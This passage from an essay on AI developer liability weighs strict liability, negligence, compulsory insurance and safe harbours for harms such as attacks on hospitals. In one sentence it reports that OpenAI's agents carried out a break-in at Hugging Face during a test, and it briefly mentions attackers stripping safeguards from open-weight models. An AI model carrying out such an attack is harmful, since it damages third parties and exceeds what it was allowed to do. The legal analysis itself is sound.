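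With a closed-weight model, the developer's records may answer both questions, and the court can order the developer to disclose them. If the attacker altered an open-weight model at home, the developer never had those records. The developer can also argue that the defect arose when the attacker removed the safeguards. The family would reply that the model was already defective on release because the safeguards were so easy to remove.

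Even if the family wins in full, the directive would compensate only about 2 percent of the €20.5 million, because the hospitals have no claim under it. They would have to rely on insurance or national negligence law. In the United States too, many courts restrict negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, and an unforeseeable criminal act can break the chain of causation. A victory for California over the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't settle when a criminal's act breaks that chain, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during a test.

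### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Supporters of strict liability for developers argue that a company should pay for the harm its business causes, and that victims can rarely prove carelessness inside a laboratory. Suppose a model causes $8 million of harm a year, and a $10 million safeguard would prevent half of it. A court in a negligence case wouldn't require the safeguard, because it costs more than it saves, so the victims would bear the $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard, but it would have to pay the $8 million, which would give it a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard or reconsider selling the model.

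The best objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for losses it could neither prevent nor insure. Blycha and colleagues similarly warn that strict liability would discourage companies from deploying agents unless they had a practical way to manage the exposure. A registry of agents is part of their proposed solution, so they have some interest in calling existing arrangements inadequate. One reply is to keep the requirement of a defect, as the EU does. A developer is then liable without proof of carelessness, but not for every crime that somebody commits with its model.

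### Who can insure a catastrophe?

Liability is of little use against a company that can't pay. The start-up described earlier, with $30 million in revenue and a frontier model, could go bankrupt after one serious accident. Compulsory insurance would give victims an insurer to collect from, and insurers could refuse to cover developers with poor security.

Insurers have almost no record of large AI losses from which to calculate a premium. They might charge too much, exclude the worst risks, or charge careful and careless developers the same. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* points to nuclear power, where insurers also had little experience at first. It proposes that developers have strict but limited liability for catastrophic events and that the law require them to carry insurance for it.

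The limit makes the risk insurable but leaves losses above it uncovered. If six developers each contributed $10 billion to a common fund, the fund would cover 6 percent of the $1 trillion loss in the earlier pandemic example. Governments would have to pay the rest or leave the victims without compensation. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore much stronger for a hospital attack than for a pandemic. For losses of ordinary size, the EU directive already lets states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

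### Protection for companies that follow the rules

The other main proposal is a safe harbour, which protects a developer from certain lawsuits if it meets a safety standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would have protected developers from some claims over professionals' use of their products if they published technical information about those products. Supporters say a safe harbour would give companies a clear target and a reason to adopt safeguards before they are required to.

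The strongest objection is that a developer could meet the standard and still know its model was dangerous. Standards fall behind quickly in this field, and the developer would have less reason to fix a problem the standard had missed. If that problem caused harm, the victim would bear the loss despite having had no say in the standard.

Supporters can answer this by weakening the protection that compliance gives. Compliance could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a danger or ignored an obvious one. Under the stricter Product Liability Directive, breaking a safety rule can create a presumption of defect, while following the rules protects a company only if the rules themselves caused the defect. The rebuttable presumption is the better compromise for negligence claims, provided that the standard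 requires real tests and safeguards, because a developer that has only published a document has done too little to deserve the presumption.
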